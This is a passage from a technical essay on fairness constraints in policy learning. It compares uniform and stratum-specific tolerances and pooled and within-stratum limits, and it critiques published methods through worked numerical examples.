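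Suppose narrowing the gap in B by x reduces reward by 5x². A's gap has to narrow more, but the same amount of narrowing loses more reward in B. These two differences cancel, so a uniform tolerance of 0.15 happens to equalise the multipliers. If narrowing B's gap reduced reward by more than this, B would get the looser limit even though its gap was smaller to begin with.

Separate tolerances can therefore earn more reward even when the starting gaps are equal. If both gaps began at 0.30 and narrowing them by x reduced reward by x² and 2x², the tolerances that lost the least reward would be 0.10 and 0.20, and the gain over a uniform tolerance would again be 0.0038. An agency can judge whether separate tolerances are worth the trouble by comparing the multipliers under its uniform tolerance. If they are close together, it has little to gain.

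### Average gap or worst gap

The premise about equity is the easiest to reject. If the agency judges a policy by its worst gap, the uniform tolerance is already optimal. To keep the worst gap at 0.15 or below, the agency has to keep every gap at 0.15 or below, which is what the uniform tolerance requires. Tightening B's tolerance further would lower the reward without improving the worst gap, and loosening A's would widen the worst gap.

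By this standard, the separate tolerances are a poor choice. They raise the worst gap from 0.15 to 0.25. If the agency would accept a worst gap of 0.25, it could set a uniform tolerance of 0.25 and lose 0.0113 points per person instead of 0.0225.

Kock and Preinerstorfer (2026), in *Regularizing fairness in optimal policy learning with distributional targets*, use a worst-case penalty. They subtract from a policy's score a multiple of the largest deviation between any protected group's outcome distribution and that of the whole population. They do not fix a tolerance, but in the running example a penalty on the worst gap produces a uniform tolerance, since the agency gains nothing by making one gap narrower than the widest. With a weight of 0.3 on the worst gap, the best policy has a gap of 0.15 in both strata, whereas the same weight on the average gap gives gaps of 0.25 and 0.05.

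The average of the *squared* gaps falls between these positions, because it gives wide gaps more weight without ignoring the others. Bian and colleagues measure unfairness this way, squaring the difference in treatment between groups at each combination of characteristics and then averaging. The table applies all three measures to the strata and shows, for each, the highest-reward policy that scores as well on fairness as a uniform tolerance of 0.15.

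| Measure of equity | Cheapest tolerances (A, B) | Loss | Saving over uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| Average squared gap | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.0276 | 0.0049 |
| Worst gap | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0 |

If the penalty for relaxing a limit grows with the square of the relaxation, the saving is halved, but A still gets the looser limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies a separate constraint to each example used to fine-tune a language model, concludes more generally that under such a penalty, constraints that are harder to meet are relaxed more.

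Cui and colleagues cap the gap in every stratum, which suits an agency that cares about the worst gap, but they score the finished policy by the average gap across strata. They also present their separate adjustments as a flexible way to balance reward and fairness where unfairness varies between strata, and these are more flexible than a single adjustment. But if the average gap is what matters, different multipliers suggest that the policy could have reached the same average while giving up less reward.

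When there are more than two groups, the largest gap between any two can also exceed every separate tolerance. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives each group its own tolerance, measured against one reference group. Two groups with tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10 can both stay within their limits and still differ from each other by 0.15 if one is above the reference group and the other is below it. Finding the largest gap therefore requires checking every pair.

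The reward-maximising split also leaves the widest gap in the stratum that was most unequal to begin with. The agency takes 0.15 off each gap, so A's goes from twice as wide as B's to five times as wide. Compared with the uniform tolerance, 5% of the Spanish speakers in A lose the service and 5% of those in B gain it. The comparison with pollution fails here because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, while a narrower gap in B does nothing for a Spanish speaker in A. Even if the split is efficient, the agency may not be able to defend it.

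An agency that cares about both the average gap and the worst gap can cap the worst gap. Suppose it wants an average gap of 0.15 and no gap above 0.20. The tolerances are then 0.20 and 0.10, and the loss is 0.025. The cap keeps three quarters of the saving and halves the increase in the worst gap, because the first swaps gain the most.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A uniform tolerance is a special case of separate tolerances, so separate ones can't earn less reward, just as adding parameters to a statistical model can't worsen its best fit to the data. A sceptic might therefore call the result trivial.

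Separate tolerances can earn more reward than a single one, but the gain can be zero. Under the equal-multiplier rule, the agency chooses one multiplier, and the data then determine the tolerance in every stratum. The rule therefore has no more numbers to tune than a uniform tolerance, which also takes one, even if there are fifty strata.

The objection does apply when separate tolerances allow more inequality than the uniform one, because loosening any binding limit raises the reward. The agency therefore has to hold the *measured* average gap fixed, not the average tolerance. For example, separate tolerances of 0.40 and 0.20 have the same average as a uniform tolerance of 0.30, and they earn 0.005 more. But B's gap is only 0.20 under the uniform tolerance, so the average gap is 0.25, compared with 0.30 under the separate tolerances. Estimated policies can also leave part of a tolerance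 unused. In one of Cui and colleagues' simulations, a tolerance of 0.25 produced an average gap of 0.19.

The average also needs sensible weights. Cui and colleagues give every stratum equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose A holds three quarters of the population and B one quarter. A percentage point of tolerance in A then affects three times as many people as one in B but counts the same in the average. The plan with the highest reward therefore sets tolerances of 0.30 in A and 0 in B, and appears to earn 0.03 points more per person than a uniform 0.15. But three quarters of the population now have a gap of 0.30, and the average weighted by people has risen from 0.15 to 0.225. If the agency holds the weighted average at 0.15 instead, the tolerances are 0.20 and 0 and the gain is 0.0075, which is again the variance of the gaps, now weighted by stratum size.

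Both versions should use the same strata, data and kinds of policy. The agency should measure the results on people whose records it did not use to set the tolerances, because estimated gaps are noisy and tolerances that fit the noise will make the saving look larger than it is.

It can be clearer to hold the reward fixed and compare the gaps. A uniform tolerance of 0.15 lowers the reward by 0.0325 points. For the same loss of reward, separate tolerances of about 0.22 and 0.02 bring the average gap down to 0.12. Separate tolerances therefore achieve more equality at the same reward, but only if the average gap is accepted as the measure of equality.

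### Tracing the whole curve

An agency can compute many policies, plot their reward against inequality, and choose a point on the curve. It doesn't have to set a tolerance before seeing how much reward it would give up.

Gultchin and colleagues, who use one tolerance for all pairs of groups, say that changing it has a similar effect to changing a multiplier. The two procedures trace the same curve when there is a single gap, but not when there are several. If the agency in the running example applies the same multiplier m, up to 0.4, to both strata, the average gap is 0.30 − m/2 and the loss is m²/4. At every average gap between 0.10 and 0.20, this loss is 0.01 lower than the loss from a uniform tolerance. Varying the multiplier gives the best available combinations of reward and average gap, while varying the uniform tolerance gives the best available combinations of reward and worst gap.

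Guo and colleagues trace a curve by running their algorithm with different tolerances and recording each group's reward. They look at the whole curve because, when the tolerance is very small, the algorithm can satisfy it by lowering one group's reward without raising the other's. They therefore discard any policy if another gives one group more reward without giving the other less, then choose the remaining policy with the smallest difference in reward between the groups.

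In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) base their method on this principle, which they compare to the medical maxim "first do no harm". The policies that survive the first step form the Pareto frontier, and the decision maker picks the fairest of them. To find the frontier, Viviano and Bradic maximise a weighted average of the two groups' welfare for many different weights. They then use the fairness measure to select the weight, so nobody has to justify one publicly. They prove that their chosen policy is at least as fair as any policy on the frontier that satisfies a fixed limit on unfairness.

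The paper objects to fixed limits because an agency can meet one by making everybody worse off. For example, a programme with places for 40% of applicants could admit no one and have a gap of zero between groups. The paper's method rules this out because it never leaves a useful place empty.

In the running example, the service is free, has room for everyone, and may use different cutoffs for different languages. Treating exactly the people who benefit is therefore best for both English and Spanish speakers, and the frontier consists of that one policy. Viviano and Bradic's rule would leave the gaps at 0.40 and 0.20, since any narrowing makes both groups worse off on average. The rule has more than one policy to choose from when groups compete for scarce places or when the law forbids the policy to use group membership. It can also be applied within a legally required fairness limit, but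 someone then has to set the tolerance.

Bian and colleagues instead put fairness before reward. They trace a frontier between two kinds of unfairness, one in who gets treated and one in how people fare afterwards, and choose the policy on it with the highest reward. This works well when the two kinds of unfairness conflict, since the frontier then contains many policies. But if some policy is perfectly fair in both respects, the method selects it, however low its reward. Applied to the gaps in A and B, it would choose exact parity in both strata and lose the full 0.10 points per person.

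They find the frontier by minimising the larger of the two weighted measures of unfairness. Changing the weights can reach every point on the frontier this way, whereas a weighted average, like fixed penalties, can miss policies where the frontier curves inward.

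## One limit for the whole population or one inside each stratum

Cui and colleagues derive two fair rules. The pooled rule limits the gap across the whole population, regardless of income band, with a single multiplier. The within-stratum rule limits the gap inside each band, with one multiplier per band. Cui and colleagues write that the within-stratum rule can balance reward and fairness "more flexibly", especially where unfairness varies a lot between strata.

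If this means that the within-stratum rule earns more reward at the same tolerance, it is wrong whenever the groups are spread across the strata in the same proportions, though it can be right otherwise.

### More multipliers mean more restrictions

In the running example, the strata are equal in size and each language group makes up half of each stratum, so the pooled gap is the mean of 0.40 and 0.20, or 0.30. To reduce it to 0.15, the agency needs a multiplier of 0.3 in both strata. Separate tolerances of 0.25 and 0.05 gave the same policy. This policy loses 0.0225 points per person, compared with 0.0325 under a within-stratum limit of 0.15.

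The pooled rule earns at least as much whenever group and stratum are independent, meaning that every group has the same share of its members in each stratum. To see why, write P(l | s) for the share of group s that belongs to stratum l. The share of the group that the policy treats is

p(s) = sum over strata of P(l | s) · p(s, l).

Under independence, P(l | s) is the same for every group and equals P(l), the stratum's share of the population. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

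pooled gap = sum over strata of P(l) · (gap in stratum l).

The pooled gap is a weighted average of the gaps inside the strata. If each of those lies between −ε and ε, so does their average, and every policy that meets the within-stratum limit also meets the pooled one. The best policy under the pooled limit is therefore chosen from a larger set, and its reward cannot be lower than that of the best policy under the within-stratum limit. This holds however quickly the loss grows. The two rewards are equal only if some best policy under the pooled limit also keeps every stratum's gap within ε.

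In the running example, the pooled rule earns 0.01 more reward than the within-stratum rule, which is the variance of the gaps across strata. Its advantage therefore grows as unfairness varies more between strata, which is where Cui and colleagues expect the within-stratum rule to do well. The within-stratum rule has more multipliers to adjust, but each extra one comes with an extra restriction. With that rule, the agency gives up some reward and gets a guarantee about every stratum.

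### Gaps that cancel

That guarantee matters most when different strata favour different groups. If stratum B stays as it is, with English speakers 0.20 ahead, and A becomes its mirror image, with Spanish speakers 0.20 ahead, the pooled gap is zero. A pooled limit then has no effect even at a tolerance of zero, although 60% of one group and 40% of the other get the service in each stratum. A within-stratum limit of 0.15 narrows both gaps by 0.05 and loses 0.0025 points per person. The pooled rule again yields more points, but only because it leaves both gaps unchanged.

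Partial cancellation can be worse, because meeting the pooled limit can widen the gap in one stratum. Suppose English speakers lead by 0.40 in A and trail by 0.10 in B, so that the pooled gap is 0.15. To meet a pooled limit of 0.05, the agency shifts both strata by 0.10 in the Spanish speakers' favour. The gap in A falls to 0.30, but the Spanish speakers' lead in B doubles to 0.20, and the agency gives up 0.01 points per person in B to make this change.

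A pooled limit therefore limits the average size of the gaps only when they all point the same way. An agency that wants to equalise multipliers without letting opposite gaps cancel out has to average the gaps' absolute values, as the comparison of separate tolerances did.

### Gaps that come from the make-up of the strata

The ordering can reverse when the groups are spread differently across the strata. Suppose the best unconstrained policy treats 80% of everyone in A and 20% of everyone in B, whatever their language. Now put 75% of English speakers in A and 25% in B, and the other way round for Spanish speakers. Neither stratum has a gap, but the overall shares are

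English speakers: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

Spanish speakers: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The pooled gap is 0.30. A within-stratum limit leaves the policy unchanged and causes no loss, even at a tolerance of zero. A pooled limit of 0.15 binds. If effects spread evenly over 8 points as before, the cutoffs move to 0.6 and −0.6 and the loss is 0.0225. The agency halves the pooled gap by creating a gap of 0.15 inside each stratum. The policy now treats 72.5% of English speakers and 87.5% of Spanish speakers in A, and 12.5% of English speakers and 27.5% of Spanish speakers in B.

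| Case | Gaps inside A and B without a limit | Pooled gap without a limit | Loss, pooled limit of 0.15 | Loss, within-stratum limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| Opposite gaps | −0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Groups spread differently | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.0225 | 0 |

Any pooled gap splits exactly into a within-stratum part and a composition part:

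within-stratum part = sum over strata of (average of P(l | s) and P(l | s′)) · (gap in stratum l)

composition part = sum over strata of (P(l | s) − P(l | s′)) · (average of p(s, l) and p(s′, l))

The within-stratum part is an average of the gaps, so a within-stratum limit keeps it at or below the tolerance. Only the composition part can raise the pooled gap above the tolerance. The within-stratum rule can therefore earn more reward than the pooled rule only if the composition part is not zero, which requires that the groups be spread differently across the strata and that the strata treat different shares of their people. If 75% of English speakers in the running example lived in A and 75% of Spanish speakers in B, the pooled gap would still be 0.30, because the average of the two groups' treatment shares is one half in both strata.

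The composition part can also hide unfairness. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* gives the example of a lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women, even though men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher at every income level. The overall rates match because 60% of the women have high incomes, compared with 10% of the men. The within-stratum part is 0.20 in the men's favour and the composition part is 0.20 in the women's favour, so the overall gap is zero and the lender meets any pooled limit.

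Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, in which a difference across a whole population disappears or changes direction within its parts. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. But Bickel and colleagues found in 1975 that admission rates within departments did not differ significantly between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. To meet a pooled limit of 5 percentage points, the university would have had to favour women within departments or move places to the departments where more women applied.

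Decisions can be unfair even when rates are equal inside each stratum. Bhadane and colleagues recount the statistician William Kruskal's objection that an unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. For example, if women applied to a department only when they were exceptionally well qualified, an admission rate equal to the men's could conceal discrimination. A within-stratum limit has the same weakness because it takes the sorting of people into strata as given.

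### Limits on a network and on its members

Researchers in federated learning have studied the same problem. They train one model on data that stay with separate clients, such as hospitals, so each client is a stratum. They call the pooled gap global and the gap inside a client local. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) states that neither global nor local fairness implies the other in general, but that the local values and the differences between clients together control the global value.

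The split above gives a simple bound of this kind. The composition part is at most the share of one group that would have to change strata to match the other group's distribution, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest average shares treated in any stratum. In the example with no gap inside either stratum, half of the English speakers would have to move and the treated shares differ by 60 percentage points, so the bound is 0.30, which equals the actual gap. If only 5% of a group had to move and the treated shares differed by the same amount, composition could add at most 0.03. An agency can calculate this bound before it chooses between the two limits.

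*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) uses information theory to separate the cases, measuring how much a person's decision and client reveal about their gender. "Unique" disparity appears in both the global and the local measure, as in the running example. "Redundant" disparity appears only in the global measure, as when the groups are distributed differently across clients but no client has a gap. "Masked" disparity appears only in the local measure, as when clients' opposite gaps cancel. None of the three amounts can be negative, so they cannot offset one another, unlike the two parts of a pooled gap.

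An agency can impose both limits. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that a hospital network needs both because it must be fair across everyone it serves and within each hospital. They look for the most accurate classifier that meets one limit for the network and one for each hospital. Each limit caps the difference between groups in how often the classifier is right about people with the same true diagnosis. The exact problem becomes very hard to solve as the number of possible diagnoses grows, so they replace the set of achievable accuracy rates with a simpler shape and solve a linear program.

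In the running example, combining a pooled limit of 0.15 with a within-stratum limit of 0.20 gives the same policy as capping the worst gap did, with a loss of 0.025.

Imposing both limits can also lose far more than imposing either one alone. In the earlier example, the agency treats 80% of people in stratum A and 20% in stratum B. Exact parity inside each stratum loses nothing, and exact parity in the whole population loses 0.09 points per person. To satisfy both, the agency must treat the same share of people in A and B, since any difference between the strata creates a pooled gap. The best common share is 50%, which loses 0.36 points per person because the agency refuses people in A who would gain up to 2.4 points and treats people in B whom the service harms by up to 2.4 points. The stratum then no longer affects anyone's chance of getting the service, although the agency had accepted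 it as a legitimate ground for decisions.

### A comparison on the same data

Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared both kinds of parity on records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants. The rule that maximised public safety detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The researchers then required equal detention rates, first in the whole population and then inside four strata defined by prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, and five or more). They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

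| Requirement | Detainees who were low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates in the whole population | 17% | 9% |
| Equal rates inside each stratum | 10% | 4% |

A person is "low risk" here if the safety-maximising rule would have released them. The within-stratum requirement reduced public safety by less than half as much as the pooled requirement did. This is probably because black defendants in these data more often had prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending, so part of the pooled gap came from how the groups were spread across the strata.

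The agency can lower the cost of the within-stratum limit by accepting more features as legitimate, so a lower cost does not make that limit better. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that if every variable counts as legitimate, the requirement does not constrain the algorithm.

### The evidence from Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues ran four simulations, repeated each 200 times, and scored the policies on 1,000 simulated people not used for training. They used the pooled rule in two simulations and the within-stratum rule in the other two, so they never compared the rules on the same data.

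| Simulation | Rule | Recorded characteristics, besides group and stratum | Reward at zero tolerance, 500 people | Reward at zero tolerance, 2,000 people | Reward at the loosest tolerance, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pooled | 3 | 1.875 | 1.911 | 1.946 (tolerance 0.15) |
| 2 | Pooled | 3 | 0.646 | 0.742 | 0.818 (tolerance 0.15) |
| 3 | Within-stratum | 30 | 0.022 | 0.199 | 0.295 (tolerance 0.25) |
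| 4 | Within-stratum | 30 | 1.668 | 1.934 | 2.083 (tolerance 0.25) |

Rewards cannot be compared across rows because each simulation has its own formula for the outcome. Extra data helped the within-stratum rule more, but the simulations of that rule also had ten times as many characteristics to learn from. In simulations 3 and 4, members of one group were more likely to belong to one of the strata, so either rule could have earned more if the researchers had run both.

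The simulations do support a different conclusion, that limiting decisions reduces reward less than limiting the information or estimates behind them. Cui and colleagues compared their pooled rule at zero tolerance with two older methods. One, by Kim and Zubizarreta, makes the estimated treatment effects independent of group. The other, by Frauen and colleagues, first converts people's characteristics into a form that does not depend on group. With 2,000 people, the pooled rule's reward was 1.911 in the first simulation, against 1.430 and 1.625 for the older methods. In the second it was 0.742, against 0.652 and 0.558. Neither simulation of the within-stratum rule included a competing method.

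Cui and colleagues applied both rules to the same dataset only in the Oregon study. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the policy on each part in turn. The table gives the average estimated reduction in medical debt per person, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Tolerance | Pooled rule | Within-stratum rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
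| 0 | $972.9 (43.6) | $987.6 (57.6) | about $15 |
| 0.15 | $980.6 (44.9) | $991.8 (61.8) | about $11 |
| 0.30 | $981.8 (44.1) | $992.6 (61.8) | about $11 |

The $15 difference in favour of the within-stratum rule at zero tolerance is small compared with the spread. If the five tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about $32. Calculating the difference within each test could give a more precise estimate, but Cui and colleagues do not report those differences.

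Most of the difference also seems unrelated to the fairness limits. At a tolerance of 0.30, the reward of both rules has stopped rising, so the limits can hardly be restricting the policies. Both rules should then produce the same unconstrained policy and the same reward, yet their rewards still differ by $11. This difference may come from the estimates, since Cui and colleagues score the policies using treatment effects predicted by a neural network. Tightening the tolerance from 0.30 to zero lowers the reward by about $9 under the pooled rule and $5 under the within-stratum rule. The remaining difference of about $4 could reflect a real advantage of limiting the gap inside each band, but it is far too small to distinguish from noise.

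The small size of the language minority helps explain why both limits lower the average outcome so little. Finkelstein and colleagues report that about 92% of the people the lottery did not select preferred English. If the proportion is similar in the data Cui and colleagues used, their rules close the gap mainly by changing decisions for the other 8% or so, which has little effect on the average.

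The outcome is also hard to measure. In a mail survey with an effective response rate of 50%, people reported what they owed for medical care. Debts in the same population were unequal. Using credit records, Finkelstein and colleagues report a median balance of about $3,200 and a mean of about $7,300 among people with debts in collection. A few people with very large debts can therefore strongly influence an estimated average.

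The two rules limit different gaps, so a shared tolerance would not make the comparison fair, even with precise estimates. Cui and colleagues report the pooled gap for the pooled rule and the average gap across bands for the within-stratum rule. They do not report either rule's effect on the other gap, so the pooled policy could have wide gaps inside the bands, and the within-stratum policy could have a wide gap overall.

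The formula from which Cui and colleagues derive their rule also multiplies each gap by the stratum's share of the population, so a given tolerance allows a larger gap. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.15 would allow a gap of 0.30 in each stratum. The loss would then be only 0.005, and the within-stratum rule would appear to beat the pooled rule only because its limit was twice as loose. The average gaps that Cui and colleagues measured stay close to the stated tolerances, so their computations probably cap the unweighted gaps. Anyone repeating the comparison should first check whether the tolerance applies to the weighted or unweighted gaps.

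None of the simulations or Oregon tests uses different tolerances for different strata, so the results cannot show how much reward an agency would gain by varying them.

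## Rules that give each subgroup its own tolerance

An agency with fifty strata can hardly debate a tolerance for each one, but it can choose one or two numbers and use a rule to calculate the tolerances from them. The equal-multiplier rule does this for an agency that cares about the average gap. Other rules start from different quantities.

| Rule | What the agency chooses | What makes the limits differ |
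|---|---|---|
| Size | One number for all subgroups | The subgroup's share of the population |
| Common target | A share of cases to count as safe, or a cap on harm | The spread of risk in the subgroup |
| Attainable minimum | A way of calculating a minimum | What the subgroup could achieve |
| Learned relaxation | Starting tolerances and a penalty for loosening them | How much reward each limit gives up |

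The common-target rule described below limits risk, and the attainable-minimum rule limits average outcomes. Neither sets a tolerance on a gap in treatment, but both solve the same problem of setting many limits at once.

### Looser limits for smaller subgroups

A policy can treat every large group alike and still treat combinations of groups very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women.

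To prevent this, they limit every subgroup in a large collection, such as all combinations of protected attributes. For each subgroup they require

share of the population × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

A single γ gives each subgroup a tolerance of γ divided by its share of the population. With γ = 0.005, the rate for a subgroup that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 1 percentage point. The limit is 10 points for a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population and 50 points for one that makes up 1%.

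The product on the left is the number of subgroup members whose decisions would have to change for the subgroup to match the current overall rate, divided by the total population. In a population of 100,000, a γ of 0.005 allows 500 such decisions, whether the subgroup has 50,000 members or 1,000. In the example of the black men and white women, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population, and its rate differs from the overall rate by 0.50. The product is 0.125, so the limit rules out this classifier only if γ is below 0.125.

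Kearns and colleagues compare a subgroup with the whole population, including the subgroup. Comparing it with everyone else instead gives a tolerance of γ / (share × (1 − share)). A subgroup containing 90% of the population then has the same tolerance as the remaining 10%, which is correct because both tolerances apply to the same gap.

The rule also applies to false positive rates, where the weight is the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true label. A large subgroup can therefore get a loose limit if few of its members have a negative true label.

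To enforce the limits, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. One trains a classifier, and the other searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted difference, which the first must then correct. They prove this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods can often do it in practice. On a communities and crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, they approximately equalised false positive rates across every subgroup that a linear threshold on those attributes can define. The resulting classifiers still had useful accuracy.

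The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common fairness methods often stayed within their fairness limits for single attributes but violated them for combinations of attributes. Searching these combinations is therefore worthwhile, whatever weights the agency uses.

The rule weights subgroups by size because small samples give unreliable rates, but this leaves small minorities with little protection. If the overall acceptance rate is 50% and γ is 0.005, the classifier can reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population without breaking the rule.

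The weight is also easy to leave out when copying the definition. The 2026 review omits it, stating the limit of Kearns and colleagues as a plain cap on the difference between a subgroup and everyone else. At a tolerance of 0.005, that version allows the 1% subgroup a difference of half a percentage point, while the original allows about 50 points.

The size rule also does not depend on reward. Suppose the agency in the running example requires each stratum's population share times its gap to be at most 0.075. The table compares this rule, for different stratum sizes, with a uniform tolerance that gives the same population-weighted average gap.

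| Population shares (A, B) | Tolerances (A, B) | Average gap | Loss, size rule | Loss, uniform tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 25%, 75% | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0175 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.0675 | 0.0581 |

When the stratum with the wide gap is small, the size rule loosens the limit that reduces reward the most. In the second row, it also happens to equalise the multipliers. When that stratum is large, the rule tightens the same limit and does worse than a uniform tolerance. B's limit in the last row does not bind because B's gap is only 0.20 before any limit is applied.

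### The size factor in Cui and colleagues' formula

Cui and colleagues may have accidentally made each stratum's tolerance depend on its size. They define their fair rule by a limit on the gap itself, but they derive it from equation 9, which multiplies each gap by the stratum's share of the population. A stratum with 10% of the population could then have a gap of up to 0.50 at a tolerance of 0.05, and would have no limit at a tolerance of 0.10.

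The extra factor appears when Cui and colleagues rewrite the gap as an average over individuals. To calculate the share of English speakers treated in a stratum, one divides by the probability of being an English speaker *and* in that stratum. They first do this, then switch to the probability of being an English speaker *given* the stratum. This shrinks the gap by multiplying it by the stratum's share. The change makes no difference for exact parity, because a gap of zero stays zero, but they then reuse the formula with ε in place of zero, where the factor matters.

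The printed estimator has the same factor, since it adds up the terms for one stratum but divides by the size of the whole sample. The theoretical guarantee, as printed, also has this factor. It shows that the weighted gap approaches ε or less as the data grow, so for a stratum that makes up 10% of the data, it limits the actual gap only to 10ε.

The measured gaps suggest that Cui and colleagues' software did not apply the weighted limits. If weighted limits bind in every stratum, the average gap must be at least ε times the number of strata. At a tolerance of ε = 0.10, the minimum is 0.20 in the simulations, which had two strata, and 0.30 in the Oregon data, which had three. Cui and colleagues measured average gaps of 0.083 and 0.102 in the simulations and 0.117 in the Oregon data. These values fit a limit of ε on the gap itself.

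The results do not settle the question, because Cui and colleagues report only averages across strata. A limit on the weighted gap would produce similar averages if it bound in one stratum of average size and the other strata had no gap. This could happen because the printed procedure sets the gap to zero wherever the limit does not bind, but it would have to happen at nearly every tolerance in all three sets of results. In one simulation, the average of 0.246 at a tolerance of 0.25 would require a gap of about 0.49 in one stratum and none in the other. A limit on the unweighted gap is the simpler explanation, and the gaps in the separate strata would confirm it.

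Anyone who programs the method from the printed formulas can correct them by multiplying ε by the stratum's share before solving for the multiplier. Without this correction, an agency that publishes a uniform tolerance would apply a different one to every stratum, and the smallest stratum would get the loosest.

### One target for every group

An agency can also fix a result that all groups should share and work backwards to the limits. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, do this for a programme in which care teams decide each week whom to contact and whether to phone, visit or refer them. All seven authors work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme and supplied the data. Their method, FG-FARL, has three steps:

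1. A model estimates the risk of an adverse event from a patient's current situation.
2. Each group gets its own risk threshold, and situations below the threshold count as safe.
3. The policy learns from past decisions which of nine actions to recommend, using only the safe situations.

The baseline, HACO, differs in the second step by using one threshold for everybody. In the main tests, this threshold is the 90th percentile of estimated risk, so about 90% of all situations count as safe.

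FG-FARL sets each group's threshold in one of two ways. In coverage mode, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the group's own risk, so about 90% of every group's situations count as safe. In harm mode, the method measures how often adverse events occur among the situations that count as safe under HACO's threshold, then adds 2 percentage points to get a cap. Each group gets the highest threshold that keeps the rate of adverse events among its own safe situations within that cap.

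The two modes favour different groups. Suppose the 90th percentile of risk is 4% in one group and 8% in another. In coverage mode, a situation with a 6% risk counts as unsafe in the low-risk group and safe in the high-risk group. The high-risk group gets equal access to the programme's recommendations but is also exposed to more harm. A binding harm cap instead excludes more of the high-risk group's situations to keep its harm rate down.

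The table shows the results for groups defined by race. Value is the policy's estimated reward. Adverse events count as negative and everything else as zero, so values closer to zero are better.

| Mode | Situations counted as safe | Harm among them | Value, FG-FARL | Value, HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 87.5–88.1% | 1.1–1.2% | −0.165941 | −0.165941 |
| Harm | 99.6–99.7% | 1.6–1.8% | −0.165938 | −0.165941 |

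Coverage mode equalised coverage at slightly below the 90% target. In harm mode, the cap seems to have had almost no effect. If harm under HACO's threshold was about 1.1%, as in coverage mode, the cap was about 3.1%, and harm stayed below 2% even with nearly every situation counted as safe. The test therefore compares a safety screen that removes about 12% of situations with one that removes almost none.

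The matching values don't show that separate thresholds can be used without lowering a policy's value. A policy that imitates the care teams' past decisions, without any safety screen, also scored −0.165938. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into the ties, explaining that adverse events are rare, that their value estimate uses only a few simple features, and that they scored every policy on the same patient histories. They also tried a more flexible neural method as a check, but its values ranged from −4.3 to 4.2, even though the reward as they define it is never positive.

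The FG-FARL paper treats the fairness measures as the more informative result. But its summary table gives coverage and harm by group only for FG-FARL, so it doesn't show how unequal coverage was under HACO's single threshold. If the groups had similar risks, the single threshold may have been nearly as fair.

Equal coverage also left outcomes unequal. Using a second estimation method, Basu and colleagues estimated a value of −0.123 for black patients and −0.206 for patients in the "other" race category, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. The coverage target sets how many situations count as safe, but it does not control how well the recommended actions work for each group.

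FG-FARL uses the single threshold, rather than a group-specific one, for groups with fewer than 200 records in the data used to set thresholds, so neither equal coverage nor the harm cap applies to these small groups.

#### Tolerances that follow differences in risk

Some differences between groups may have a good explanation. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, allow a larger difference in false positive rates where the groups differ more in risk:

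allowed difference in false positive rates = λ × difference in average risk.

The agency calculates λ by adding the costs of a false positive and a false negative, then dividing by the cost it assigns to unequal error rates. If all three costs are equal, λ is 2.

Suppose every defendant in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and every defendant in another has a 49% chance. A rule that labels everyone above 50% as high risk has a false positive rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. With λ = 2, the allowed difference is only 0.04, so the rule fails. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the formula would allow a difference of 1.96, which imposes no limit because two rates can differ by at most 1. The formula does not allow a lower-risk group to have a higher false positive rate.

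Setting λ to zero requires equal error rates, while a very large λ allows almost any disparity between groups whose risks differ. The weakness is that the agency has to estimate risk from recorded outcomes. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group, the records overstate that group's risk of reoffending, and the formula allows more false positives in that group.

### A minimum based on what each group could achieve

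Resettlement agencies decide where in a country newly arrived refugees will live, and the choice affects whether they find work. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) studies algorithms that predict each person's chance of employment in every location and assign people to maximise average employment. Each location has a limited number of places. People arrive one at a time, and the agency can't change an assignment later.

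Freund and colleagues give each group a minimum for its average chance of employment. The agency doesn't choose these minimums directly. It chooses one of three rules for calculating them:

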